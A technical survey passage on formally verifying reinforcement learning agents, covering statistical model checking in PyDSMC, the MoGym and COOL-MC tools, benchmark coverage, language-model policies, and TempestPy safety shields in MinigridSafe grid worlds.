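If an agent has no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its failure probability runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%. The agent may therefore still fail as often as once in 270 runs. The normal interval runs from 0 to 0, which would suggest that the agent never fails. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but wider interval, with an upper limit of about 4.3%.

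Halving the upper limit takes about twice as many runs. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 37,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3.7 million. Under the safest possible policy in the blood bank model, the probability of running out of stock is about 3 in 10 billion, so it would take more than three billion simulated runs on average to observe one shortage.

### How PyDSMC chooses a statistical method

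PyDSMC, a Python tool from 2025, applies DSMC to agents in any Gymnasium environment. It chooses the statistical method based on a few settings. The user can fix the number of runs or the computing time and accept the precision that results. In the sequential setting, the user instead specifies the precision, and the tool runs until it reaches it.

The user also has to describe the quantity. Success or failure is binomial, because each run gives 1 or 0. A return can be bounded, if its lowest and highest possible values are known, or unbounded. Gros and colleagues give these choices:

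| Quantity | Standard, fixed runs | Standard, sequential | Sound, fixed runs | Sound, sequential, absolute error | Sound, sequential, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Normal interval | Chow-Robbins | Clopper-Pearson | Clopper-Pearson | EBStop |
| Bounded | Student's t | Sequential Student's t | DKW | Hoeffding | EBStop |
| Unbounded | Student's t | Sequential Student's t | None | None | None |

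Student's t interval is a variant of the normal interval that works somewhat better for small samples. No method is sound for unbounded quantities, because a reward too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to change the average by any amount.

The bounds also affect the number of runs needed. For a quantity between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality requires (b − a)² times as many runs as for a probability with the same error. Under Momba Gym's default rewards, the return lies between −100 and 100 if the agent never chooses an unavailable action. Estimating the average return with an error of at most 1 at 95% confidence then takes 73,778 runs. If the user enters bounds that are too narrow, the guarantee no longer holds.

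With a fixed number of runs, PyDSMC can use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW), which limits the error of the whole distribution of results. For 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the observed share of runs below any given return is off by at most 1.4 percentage points. The lower end of the interval for the average return is the average after replacing the highest 1.4% of results with the lowest possible value, and the upper end is the average after replacing the lowest 1.4% with the highest possible value. The interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. It can also be very lopsided. In the Atari game Breakout, an average of 1.55 and a maximum possible score of 864 led to an interval from 1.52 to 13.28.

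An absolute error is a fixed number, such as 0.01, while a relative error is a percentage of the estimated value. For a probability of 0.5, a relative error of 5% means ±0.025, which takes roughly 1,500 runs according to the normal approximation. For a failure probability of 0.001, the same relative error means ±0.00005 and takes about 1.5 million runs. An absolute error of 0.01 would need far fewer runs, but it would be too large to distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from one ten times as high. EBStop, the sound method for relative errors, estimates how much the results vary and checks after every run whether to stop.

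By default, PyDSMC aims for a relative error of 5% at 95% confidence. It also uses the standard methods unless users request a sound one. Gros and colleagues chose the standard methods because they are the most common and need fewer runs, but they consider sound methods preferable for safety-critical applications. In their experiments, Clopper-Pearson needed about twice as many runs as the normal interval.

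The default is risky for rare failures. If the error target is absolute and the first batch of runs contains no failures, the normal interval has zero width and meets any target, so the tool can stop. In one of Gros and colleagues' tests, the estimate of an agent's collision probability met its target after 1,000 runs, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. The sound option is therefore the better choice when testing for rare accidents.

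### Worst cases over unresolved choices

An estimate applies only to how the simulator resolves the choices outside the agent's control. In the building with two doors and a coin-flipping porter, more runs would bring the estimate closer to 0.5 but would never reveal the worst-case probability of 0.

One remedy is to sample ways of resolving the choices as well. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) builds on a technique that represents each policy by a single number. At every choice, the program combines this number with the current state to produce a pseudorandom decision. The same number and state always produce the same decision, so the program can try many policies without storing a table for any of them. It simulates each policy and keeps the worst or best.

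Sampling can find bad cases, but it does not show that there are no worse ones. Suppose a porter chooses between two doors in each of 20 rooms, and the robot fails only if he makes one particular combination of choices. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, so trying 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one. D'Argenio and colleagues note that simple sampling may be inefficient, and they improve the search by concentrating on promising candidates.

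In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck compare this kind of sampling on Racetrack with exact model checking and with neural networks checked by simulation. The three approaches have different purposes, since only the last evaluates an already trained agent.

### Requirements without a time limit

For a requirement such as "reach the goal within 200 steps", the result of each simulated run is known after at most 200 steps. If the requirement has no step limit, there may be no clear point at which to stop a run. Suppose a robot keeps trying to open a door and succeeds with probability 0.0001 at each attempt. It will eventually get through with probability 1, but only about 63% of runs succeed within 10,000 attempts. The Racetrack study stopped runs at 10,000 steps. A similar limit here would give an estimate of about 0.63 if the tool counted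 unfinished runs as failures, and more runs would not correct the error.

To end a run correctly, the simulator has to detect when the run can no longer reach the goal. This is easy if every failure leads to a single state that the run cannot leave, as in the four-state model. According to Budde and colleagues, most verification models have this structure, and their version of modes relies on it. But a trained agent can also get stuck in a loop, such as driving in circles without crashing. Detecting such a loop statistically requires a known lower limit on the model's transition probabilities and a record of the states the run has visited. This record can grow as large as the state space, which removes the memory advantage of simulation.

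Expected totals are even harder to bound, because individual runs can take arbitrarily long even when the expected number of steps to a goal is finite. Budde and colleagues prove that sound estimates are possible for a finite Markov chain if the user knows bounds on its number of states, its rewards and its smallest transition probability, but the necessary run length is impractical. Even for a chain with five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05 and an allowed error of 1, their formula requires a run-length limit of more than 500 million steps.

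In practice, they recommend calculating only a lower bound for such totals. The program follows the DKW method, replacing the largest results with 0 and then taking the average. On their test problems, the gap between this bound and the true value shrank by a factor of about 2.6 each time they increased the number of runs tenfold. A lower bound can show that an agent collects at least a certain reward, but it cannot show that the agent's expected cost or travel time stays below a limit, which is often needed to meet a safety requirement.

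## Which verification benchmarks and which agents have been covered

MoGym can load MDPs in the JANI format if they have a reach-avoid property, and COOL-MC can load MDPs in the PRISM language. Together they accept a large share of the decision problems that verification researchers have collected. But researchers have trained agents on only a few of these problems, and some of that training failed to produce a useful agent to check. Only one model from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set (QVBS), a small driving problem, appears to have published results for a successfully trained neural agent. Most results come from games and from models written for a particular study. The agents are more varied than the MDPs, and since 2025 have included language models.

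### The two main collections

The older collection is the PRISM benchmark suite, which has 24 examples in the PRISM language. Many have adjustable parameters, so one example can produce both small and very large models. In the Zeroconf model, which represents a protocol by which devices joining a network choose their own addresses, the user can set the number of existing devices, the number of messages a new device sends to test an address, and a deadline. More than 60 scientific papers used the suite in its first seven years.

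Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues included all of it in a larger collection, QVBS, which they describe in *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* (2019). QVBS then had 72 models, including ten from the 2006 and 2008 planning competitions. Each model comes with suggested parameter values and reference results, so a user who trains an agent on one may already have the best achievable probability to compare the agent with.

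Twenty-two of the models are Markov chains, nine discrete-time and 13 continuous-time, which give an agent no decisions to make. Another 18 are Markov automata, which combine choices with random waiting times, and seven are probabilistic timed automata, which have clocks. The remaining 25 are MDPs, the type that MoGym and COOL-MC work with.

These 25 MDPs come with 61 properties. Forty concern the probability of reaching certain states without a step limit, which MoGym's reach-avoid form can express. Three concern reaching states within a step limit, and 18 concern expected rewards. Hartmanns and colleagues count properties instead of models, and one model can have several, so their figures do not show how many MDPs have at least one suitable property. With 40 suitable properties, that number is probably not far below 25.

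Verification tools have been tested on these collections far more thoroughly than reinforcement learning agents have. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports that a 2019 competition compared nine tools on 100 QVBS problems. *Playing Games with your PET* (2024) presents a model checker and reports its results on all the QVBS Markov chains and MDPs that are written in the PRISM language and have a reachability objective. No one appears to have published a comparable study of reinforcement learning agents on QVBS, the PRISM suite or another large set of JANI models.

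Comparing methods on only a few examples can be misleading. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, many verification tools performed similarly on a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, but their running times diverged on reinforcement learning tasks. Conclusions about learning algorithms that rest on two or three verification models could be just as unreliable.

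### MoGym's two successes and two failures

MoGym's developers trained agents on Racetrack and on three MDPs from QVBS. In cdrive.2, a car has to cross a city with traffic lights without an accident. In elevators, the agent uses lifts to bring coins to a certain floor, and a lift may fall to a lower one. In firewire_dl, devices connected by a FireWire cable elect a leader.

All four agents used deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network that estimates the future return of each action. Training on an ordinary laptop took about a minute for cdrive.2 and 22 minutes for Racetrack. The best cdrive.2 agent was optimal within simulation error. The best Racetrack agent reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30% (about one failure in 37 runs), compared with 99.99% (one in 10,000) for the best possible policy.

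Training failed on elevators and firewire_dl. The agents reached the goal during training, but the neural networks did not generalise from these successes to a reliable policy. The developers suspect the action space was the cause. In a grid game, "left" has a similar effect almost everywhere, so what a neural network learns about it in one cell is useful in the next. In a network of automata, by contrast, many labels exist only to make certain automata move together, and a label may apply in just a few situations.

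Suppose a model has 200 such labels, of which two are available in a typical state. The neural network needs 200 outputs, and an untrained agent picking at random chooses an available action only 1% of the time. MoGym's default rewards give each unavailable choice the same penalty as a failure, −100. Even when the agent finds a useful action, it may learn little about the other 199.

This explanation is plausible, and the developers cite earlier evidence that deep reinforcement learning does poorly with many actions. But their experiment did not vary the action space, so it cannot separate this cause from others. Another possible cause is that all the agents trained on the QVBS models used the default observation setting, which hides local variables. An agent without this information may sometimes reach the goal without learning a reliable policy, which the developers also observed. They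 also note that deep Q-learning is sensitive to its settings and may need a lot of tuning.

Both cdrive.2 and elevators come from planning competitions, yet the agent learned one of them in a minute. Coming from a planning competition therefore doesn't determine whether the agent can learn a model, so the difference must lie in details such as the number of actions or the distance to the goal.

Researchers could narrow this down with a fairly simple experiment that trains the same agent on elevators and firewire_dl, changing one setting at a time. They could show the agent all the variables in one run and, in another, use Momba Gym's list of applicable actions to exclude unavailable ones. If excluding those actions alone made training succeed, this would support the developers' explanation. If showing all the variables alone did so, the observation setting would be the more likely cause.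 No one appears to have published such a test in the four years since MoGym was published.

For firewire_dl, MoGym's training objective also differs from the corresponding property in PRISM's suite, which is the lowest probability that the devices elect a leader before the deadline. The choices in the model represent circumstances that the protocol has to cope with, so this minimum describes its worst case. MoGym rewards its agent for reaching the goal, which trains it to make these choices in the protocol's favour, so even a perfect agent would find the best case instead of the worst.

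### COOL-MC's environments

In their 2022 paper, Gross and colleagues write that COOL-MC can handle MDPs from QVBS that are in the PRISM format. This is credible for loading and simulating models, because the tool reads the PRISM language. But the paper's results cover seven other environments: Frozen Lake, Taxi, Collision Avoidance, Smart Grid, Stock Market and simplified versions of the Atari games James Bond and Crazy Climber. MoGym's failures show that an agent may fail to learn a QVBS model even when the tool can load it.

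At the time, COOL-MC offered Q-learning, deep Q-learning, hill climbing and REINFORCE. Hill climbing makes small random changes to a policy and keeps those that increase its return. REINFORCE adjusts a policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

In 2026, Gross applied the tool to three practical decision problems. All three agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

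| Problem | States in MDP | States in chain | Result for the agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | Survival: 87.51% | 87.51% |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | Bridge failure within 20 years: 3.55% | 0% |
| Platelet ordering | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | Empty stock within 200 steps: 2.9% | About 3 in 10 billion |

The sepsis agent chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It matches the best possible survival probability, but its training relied heavily on an optimal policy computed in advance. Gross used Storm to compute this policy and trained the network to imitate it. In the reinforcement learning stage, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with a randomly chosen optimal one. The result shows that a network can reproduce the optimal policy for this model, but it is weak evidence that an agent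 would discover such a policy from rewards alone. The method also requires solving the full MDP first, which is impossible for the very large models where a trained agent would be most useful.

In the bridge study, Gross modelled three bridges, each with a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year, the agent chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. The budget is 10 units per four-year cycle and a replacement costs 4, so the agent can never replace all three bridges at once. If it chooses a combination it cannot afford, the simulator instead carries out the first available combination in the list, which is to do nothing on any bridge.

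Storm computed an 11.9% probability that at least one bridge reaches a critical condition and a 3.55% probability that one fails. Another policy could avoid both outcomes entirely. Gross made up some of the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so these numbers describe the agent's performance in the model and are not estimates for real bridges.

The bridge and platelet agents learned without an optimal policy to imitate, and both fell short of the best possible performance. Comparing them with the sepsis agent does not show how much imitation helped, because the problems also differ in size and rewards. The bridge and platelet rewards include costs as well as safety, so even an agent that maximised its reward might not minimise the probability of failure.

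All three problems come from research on medical treatment or operations planning, and Gross encoded them in PRISM for these studies. The studies show that COOL-MC works on models that have a realistic purpose and over a million states, but they do not extend its coverage of the established verification benchmarks.

### Language models and other unusual agents

Building an induced chain requires only the agent's choices, so researchers have also checked agents very unlike the usual neural networks. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares ordinary REINFORCE agents with agents that use a quantum circuit to choose their actions. It covers three environments and models errors in the circuit's gates, so the computed probabilities account for them. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) uses Storm to check policies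 learned by imitation.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to language models. For each state s, the program writes a prompt I(s) that describes the task and the current situation. The language model f produces an answer, and a parser O extracts an action from it. The policy is therefore

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

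Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the researchers fixed the random seed to always get the same answer to the same prompt. COOL-MC then built the induced chain as usual.

They tested five openly available models on three of COOL-MC's environments and compared them with deep Q-learning agents. These are the probabilities of eventually running out of fuel, falling into the water or going bankrupt:

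| Agent | Taxi: no fuel | Frozen Lake: water | Stock Market: bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, four of the language models did barely better than chance. A player who picks every direction at random falls into the water with a probability of about 0.99.

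Mistral never reaches the goal, even though its result looks perfect. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, while the shortest route to the goal on this 4 × 4 map passes through seven cells, including the start. The figures fit a policy that always chooses "up", which would leave the player sliding left and right along the top row, where it starts, forever. A reach-avoid objective would have given this policy a success probability of 0.

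The taxi results have a similar problem. The prompt tells the language model to reach a petrol station and lists only the four directions of movement, so a model that follows it never picks up a passenger. Gemma 3 4B avoided running out of fuel, but unlike the deep Q-learning agent, it was not doing the taxi's job. In the stock market, an agent that never buys anything cannot go bankrupt, so a bankruptcy probability of 0 does not show that an agent trades well.

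These language models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find the best prompts, so the results are little evidence of how well larger models would do. The results also apply only to the combination of language model, prompt, parser and random seed that was checked, so the policy must be checked again if the prompt is reworded.

Checking language models is slow because they take much longer than a small neural network to choose an action. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. At this rate, a chain as large as the one for platelet ordering would take almost two months. Llama 3.2 took 13 seconds for Frozen Lake and would take a little over an hour for the larger chain.

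As with COOL-MC's other agents, the policy must be memoryless, so the language model treats each state as a new conversation. Many practical agents base their decisions on a record of earlier actions and results, and adding this record to the state could make the chain enormous.

### Coverage by tool

The table lists the models on which each tool or method has been used with agents, including MoGym's failed attempts.

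| Tool or method | Models | Agents | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mungojerrie | More than 100 examples supplied with the tool | Tabular learners | ω-regular requirements, exact |
| MoGym (2022) | cdrive.2 and Racetrack; training failed on elevators and firewire_dl | Deep Q-learning | Reach-avoid, by simulation |
| COOL-MC (2022) | Frozen Lake, Taxi, Collision Avoidance, Smart Grid, Stock Market, James Bond, Crazy Climber | Q-learning, hill climbing, deep Q-learning and REINFORCE available | Reachability with or without a step limit, expected steps, exact |
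| COOL-MC extensions (2024–2025) | Freeway, Crazy Climber, Avoidance, Pokémon battles, slot machines | Randomising policies, several agents taking turns | PCTL, exact |
| COOL-MC with language models (2025) | Taxi, Frozen Lake, Stock Market | Five language models | Reachability, exact |
| COOL-MC case studies (2026) | Sepsis treatment, bridge maintenance, platelet ordering | PPO | PCTL, exact |
| Quantum policies (2025) | Three environments | Quantum and ordinary REINFORCE | PCTL |
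| Predicate abstraction (2022–2026) | JANI models of Racetrack and planning problems | Small neural networks | Safety, later also limits on probabilities |

Mungojerrie has the most examples, but its learners are tabular and many of the examples test reward schemes. The same few games recur across the tools for neural agents. This makes it easier to compare different agents on one problem, as with the language models, but shows little about other kinds of problem.

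### Why so few verification models

Almost a third of the models in QVBS are unsuitable because they have no choices, and another third because they involve continuous time. This does not explain why researchers have tried so few of the 25 MDPs.

The size of the models does not explain it either. Hartmanns and colleagues list 82 suggested parameter settings for the MDPs. Of these, 31 produce at most 10,000 states, 24 more produce up to a million, and only six exceed ten million. COOL-MC has handled a chain with 1.77 million states on a laptop, and both training and statistical model checking can avoid storing the states. Most of the MDPs therefore have at least one version small enough to use.

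A more serious obstacle is that many verification models have no obvious agent. In a protocol model, nondeterminism often represents message delays or the order in which devices act, and the modeller wants to know whether the protocol works regardless. For example, PRISM's suite includes a protocol in which several processes must agree on the result of a coin toss. One of the properties to check is the highest probability that they finish without agreeing, so an agent trained on it would learn to make the protocol fail.

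Such an agent could still be useful. If it makes the protocol fail with probability 0.1, the worst-case failure probability is at least 0.1, even if the model is too large for an exact calculation. But this is a search for weaknesses, and it requires a different reward from MoGym's default if the property specifies a minimum.

A well-designed protocol can also be a poor training task. Suppose a protocol succeeds with a probability between 0.998 and 0.999, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The best and worst agents then differ by at most 0.001, so researchers cannot use the model to tell which learning algorithm is better. The sepsis model is more useful because its survival probability ranges from 63.3% to 87.51%. Researchers could calculate this range for each small QVBS model and leave out those where it is narrow.

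How much of the state an agent can see depends partly on settings. Protocol models often keep each device's progress in local variables, which Momba Gym hides by default. Showing all the variables makes optimal behaviour possible for a memoryless policy, because in a finite MDP some memoryless policy that sees the full state is always optimal for reaching a goal without a step limit. It also gives the network more inputs and may give the agent information that a real device would not have.

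Sparse rewards, such as MoGym's default of 0 for ordinary moves, make learning harder even when the agent can see everything. If reaching the goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four available actions each time, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. The reward in COOL-MC's taxi model gives much more guidance, because the penalty at each step is smaller when the taxi is closer to its passenger or destination. But sparse rewards do not fully explain MoGym's failures, since those agents did sometimes reach the goal.

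These difficulties arise because the benchmarks were built for verification. Contributors to the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set must provide models with a precise mathematical meaning, a JANI version and at least one reachability or expected-reward property. They do not have to specify which automaton an agent should control, what the agent should observe or how to reward its progress. Hartmanns and colleagues also sought out problems that are hard for model checkers, such as those involving rare events, which an agent may never encounter during training.

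However, 13 of the 25 MDPs concern planning, scheduling or managing operations, where a decision-maker is more likely to control the choices. Ten come from planning competitions, and MoGym's developers used only two of these. The other eight are a good starting point for a broader study, because they were written for programs that have to find good actions.

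## Reinforcement learning environments that have no formal model

MoGym and COOL-MC let agents train on verification models, but they cannot check an agent that plays an original Atari game or controls a robot in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, because these environments don't come with a JANI or PRISM file. PyDSMC doesn't need such a file because it estimates probabilities from simulated runs alone. MinigridSafe, a collection of grid worlds, generates a PRISM model for each environment, and TempestPy uses this model to block risky actions during training.

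### Simulation without a model

In PyDSMC, a property is a Python function that takes a completed Gymnasium episode and returns a number. The tool includes functions for the return, the number of steps and whether the agent reached its goal, and users can add their own. On the tool's package page, Gros and colleagues define a crash as an episode in which the last reward is −100. This definition takes one line of code but depends on how the simulator calculates rewards. If a car could earn 10 points for reaching a checkpoint in the same step that it crashed, the last reward would be −90 and the function would miss the crash.

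In their 2025 paper, Gros and colleagues evaluated one agent in each of eight environments. These are some of the results, with undiscounted returns:

| Environment | Task | Mean return | Other results | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Reach a goal among moving obstacles | 0.25 | Goal 49%, collisions 0.0, 112 steps | 45 min |
| MountainCar | Drive up a hill | 95.12 | Goal 100%, average acceleration 0.08 | 3 min |
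| PGTG | Drive to a finishing line | 208.79 | Goal 84%, crash 8% | 2 min |
| Breakout | Destroy blocks with a ball (Atari) | 25.81 | First life lost after 259 steps | 10 h 38 min |
| Ant | Walk on four legs (MuJoCo) | 1,017 | Torque penalties −502, 780 steps | 33 min |
| Half Cheetah | Run fast (MuJoCo) | 3,247 | Negative return 0.9% | 2 min |
| Humanoid | Walk on two legs (MuJoCo) | 4,782 | Contact penalties −119, 937 steps | 12 min |
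| Humanoid Standup | Stand up (MuJoCo) | 146,414 | Contact penalties −52 | 2 min |

The returns are on different scales, so they cannot be compared across environments. Even within one environment, a return can be hard to interpret without the other results.

### An agent that stands still

In the Minigrid task, the agent starts in a random cell and has to reach a goal while three obstacles move at random. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, moves into an obstacle or has taken 144 steps. Reaching the goal after n steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9n/144, a collision gives −1, and running out of steps gives 0.

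Very different agents could have an average return of 0.25. For example, an agent that always finished almost immediately, reaching the goal in 62.5% of episodes and colliding in the other 37.5%, would score about the same. But the tested agent reached the goal in 49% of episodes and had a collision probability of 0.0, so in the other 51% it must have run out of time. These episodes contribute 0.51 × 144 ≈ 73 steps to the average length of 112. The successful ones therefore took about 79 steps on average, which gives an expected return of

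0.49 × (1 − 0.9 × 79/144) ≈ 0.25.

Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until time runs out, but their figures would also fit an agent that keeps moving without ever finding the goal. A property that counts how often the agent changes cells would distinguish the two. Standing still is plausible because waiting has no penalty, while a collision loses 1 point. The agent trained for only 50,000 steps, so the result is little evidence of how well deep Q-learning can do on this task.

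PyDSMC ran until every property met its precision target, which took 249,000 episodes. The narrow interval for the episode length suggests that the final results use all of them. If none ended in a collision, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would be about 0.0015%. Gros and colleagues give only the rounded value of 0.0, so a few collisions may have occurred.

The Breakout agent may have a similar problem. It loses its first life after 259 steps on average. At that rate, its five lives would last about 1,300 steps, but the average game lasts 26,484. Unless the two figures count steps differently, the agent spends most of the game neither losing lives nor scoring many points. Gros and colleagues do not discuss this.

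In Ant, an episode ends early if the robot's body is too high or too low, and episode length varies widely. Gros and colleagues attribute the early endings to the agent's use of large torques, because the penalties for torque are high. This is plausible, but an average over all episodes cannot establish it. Comparing the penalty per step in short and long episodes would be a better test.

### Incorrect bounds in the traffic environment

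PGTG (Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues, 2026) is a driving environment with randomly generated tracks, where an agent has to manage its momentum among obstacles and unpredictable traffic. Gros and colleagues state that the undiscounted return in PGTG lies between −100 and 150, but they report a mean of 208.79. A mean cannot lie outside the range of its values, so the stated bounds must be wrong.

The description of the rewards explains the discrepancy. Crossing the finish line gives 150 points and the subgoals along the track add 100 in total, so a perfect run earns 250. This fits the reported mean, because 84% of 250 is 210 and the remaining runs change the average only slightly. The lower bound may also be wrong for some maps. PGTG's documentation lists a default penalty of 50 for running a red light, which does not end the episode, so a car that runs a red light and then crashes can score less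 than −100.

Gros and colleagues used EBStop for this return. EBStop's guarantee depends on the return's bounds, which limit how much rare outcomes missing from the sample could change the average. Suppose 1,000 runs all return 100, but an unseen outcome has a probability of 0.1%. If the lowest possible return is −100, this outcome lowers the true average by at most 0.2. If the return can fall to −100,000, the outcome could lower the average by about 100.

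With Hoeffding's inequality, correcting the range from 250 to 350 points would almost double the number of runs needed. The effect on EBStop is smaller because it also uses the variation in the sample. If the researchers gave the tool the bounds stated in the paper, the interval of 203.56 to 214.0 has no formal guarantee. The estimate is still probably close to the true value, since the normal interval for 23,000 runs would be much narrower, at about ±1.3. A program could catch this kind of mistake by stopping when a result falls outside the user's bounds.

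### Generating a PRISM model from a grid world

Finding the best possible agent or the worst possible opponent requires a formal model, and most reinforcement learning researchers do not know how to write one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) addresses this with MinigridSafe, an extension of Minigrid that translates its environments into the PRISM language.

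MinigridSafe adds several sources of danger. Slippery tiles can move the agent to a neighbouring tile, with probabilities that the user chooses. With "sticky" actions, the agent may randomly repeat an action several times. Other actors follow lists of tasks, such as going to a certain cell, moving at random or following the agent.

The user defines the grid in Python and calls `write_prism()`, which writes a PRISM model in which names such as "AgentLava" refer to parts of the grid or conditions of the agent. Each move becomes a command with a condition and probabilities. For example, if a tile pushes the agent east with probability 0.1, the command for moving north might be `[north] onSlope & !wallNorth -> 0.9:(y'=y-1) + 0.1:(x'=x+1);`.

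This translation is feasible because the environments consist of a limited number of components. The translator needs a rule for each kind of tile, action and actor, but it does not have to interpret arbitrary Python code. Pranger and Könighofer write that the environment and its model match by construction, which depends on the translator being correct. Researchers could test the translator by comparing how often the agent slips in the simulator with the slip probabilities in the generated model.

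### How TempestPy calculates risk

TempestPy is a Python library for computing shields, which block actions that are too risky according to a model. It builds on Tempest, a C++ program that extends the model checker Storm. Before TempestPy, users had to run Tempest from the command line, read its output and write code to connect the result to a learning program.

The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety property and a threshold. For each action a in each state s, the library calculates

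risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ under any policy. The risk is therefore the probability of failure if the agent takes this action now and then behaves as safely as possible.

In the four-state model from the first section, state 3 is unsafe. The lowest probability of reaching it is 0.2 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. The two actions in state 0 have these risks:

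- a0: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14
- a1: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68

With a threshold of 0.2, the shield allows a0 and blocks a1. With a threshold of 0.1, neither action passes. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and TempestPy's pre-shield then allows only the least risky action, a0.

The property can have a step limit. One of Pranger and Könighofer's examples allows an action if its risk of leading to an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 5%. Such a shield does not account for dangers more than 15 steps away. TempestPy calculates the risks once, before training, so a user can try several thresholds without repeating the model checking.

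### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. This requires a learning algorithm that supports such lists, and many algorithms do not. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if its risk is too high. The user sets the replacement rule, such as always braking in a car, picking the safest available action, or picking the allowed action with the highest estimated return.

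A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning. Suppose an agent chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead. If the algorithm credits the resulting reward to "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating has the effects of braking. It may then keep proposing an action that would be dangerous without the shield.

During training, TempestPy must match each observation to a state of the PRISM model. In MinigridSafe, the two already match. For other environments, the user writes a Python function that takes an observation and returns a value for each PRISM variable. This function can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the agent's score, but it must round continuous values to those in the model. If the model uses whole metres and a robot is 2.9 metres from an edge, the function should return 2, because rounding up to 3 could make the shield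 use a risk value that is too low.

The observation must also contain enough information. If an agent cannot see an obstacle behind it, the function cannot supply the obstacle's position. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) describes support for models whose players have full information and leaves partial information to future work.

### Other actors as adversaries

If a MinigridSafe environment includes adversarial actors, the translator produces a stochastic game, in which different players control different states. The risk calculation then assumes that the agent tries to stay safe while the other actors try to make it fail. In the building with two doors and a porter, for example, each door would have a risk of 1.

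A shield computed this way protects the agent against anything the actors can do in the model, including behaviour that never occurred in training. It may also be too cautious. If a guard always walks the same route, for example, the shield may still block paths that the guard could reach in time only by chasing the agent.

### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer tested the shields in two grid worlds and averaged results over five training runs per setting. The shielded agents used a version of PPO that accepts a list of allowed actions, and the unshielded agents used ordinary PPO.

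In the first environment, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava. On a slippery tile, it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the slope. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The researchers compared training with a shield, at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, to training without one. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

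The threshold determines how close to the lava the agent may walk. If each slip moves the agent one tile, then for each extra tile of distance the agent must slip once more to reach the lava, which lowers the risk roughly tenfold. A threshold of 0.001 therefore keeps the agent about one tile further away than a threshold of 0.01.

In the second environment, an adversary patrols the grid. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 if the adversary catches it and −0.01 for each step. With a threshold of 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. Without a shield, the agent's rewards stayed low and the adversary kept catching it.

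These experiments show that a shield can make training both safer and faster, but they do not rule out that ordinary PPO could solve the tasks with other settings or longer training. The comparison also favours the shielded agents because they benefit from a complete model of the dangers. In a grid world this small, a model checker could use the same model to compute a good policy without training. A shield is more useful when the dangers fit into a small model but the whole task does not.

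### Why a shielded agent can still fail

With a threshold of 0.01, an allowed action may have up to a 1% chance of leading to failure. Even if the agent failed in only 0.1% of training episodes, 10,000 episodes would include about ten failures. The agent can also end up by chance in a dangerous state, where the shield has to allow an action whose risk is above the threshold.

A positive threshold does not limit the risk over a whole episode either. Suppose each step along a cliff has a 0.9% chance of ending in a fall, and the agent can walk away at any time without risk. Every step along the cliff passes a 1% threshold, because the risk calculation assumes that the agent will walk away immediately afterwards. But the shield does not force it to. An agent that takes 50 steps along the cliff falls with probability 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 36%.

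Pranger and Könighofer state that the shield provably enforces the threshold, which is true for individual actions outside dangerous states but not for a whole run. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a similar shield and note that it ignores the risks an agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

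A threshold of 0 avoids these problems if the property has no step limit. When an action has a risk of 0, every state it can lead to also has an action with a risk of 0. An agent that starts in a state with such an action therefore never fails, as long as the model is correct.

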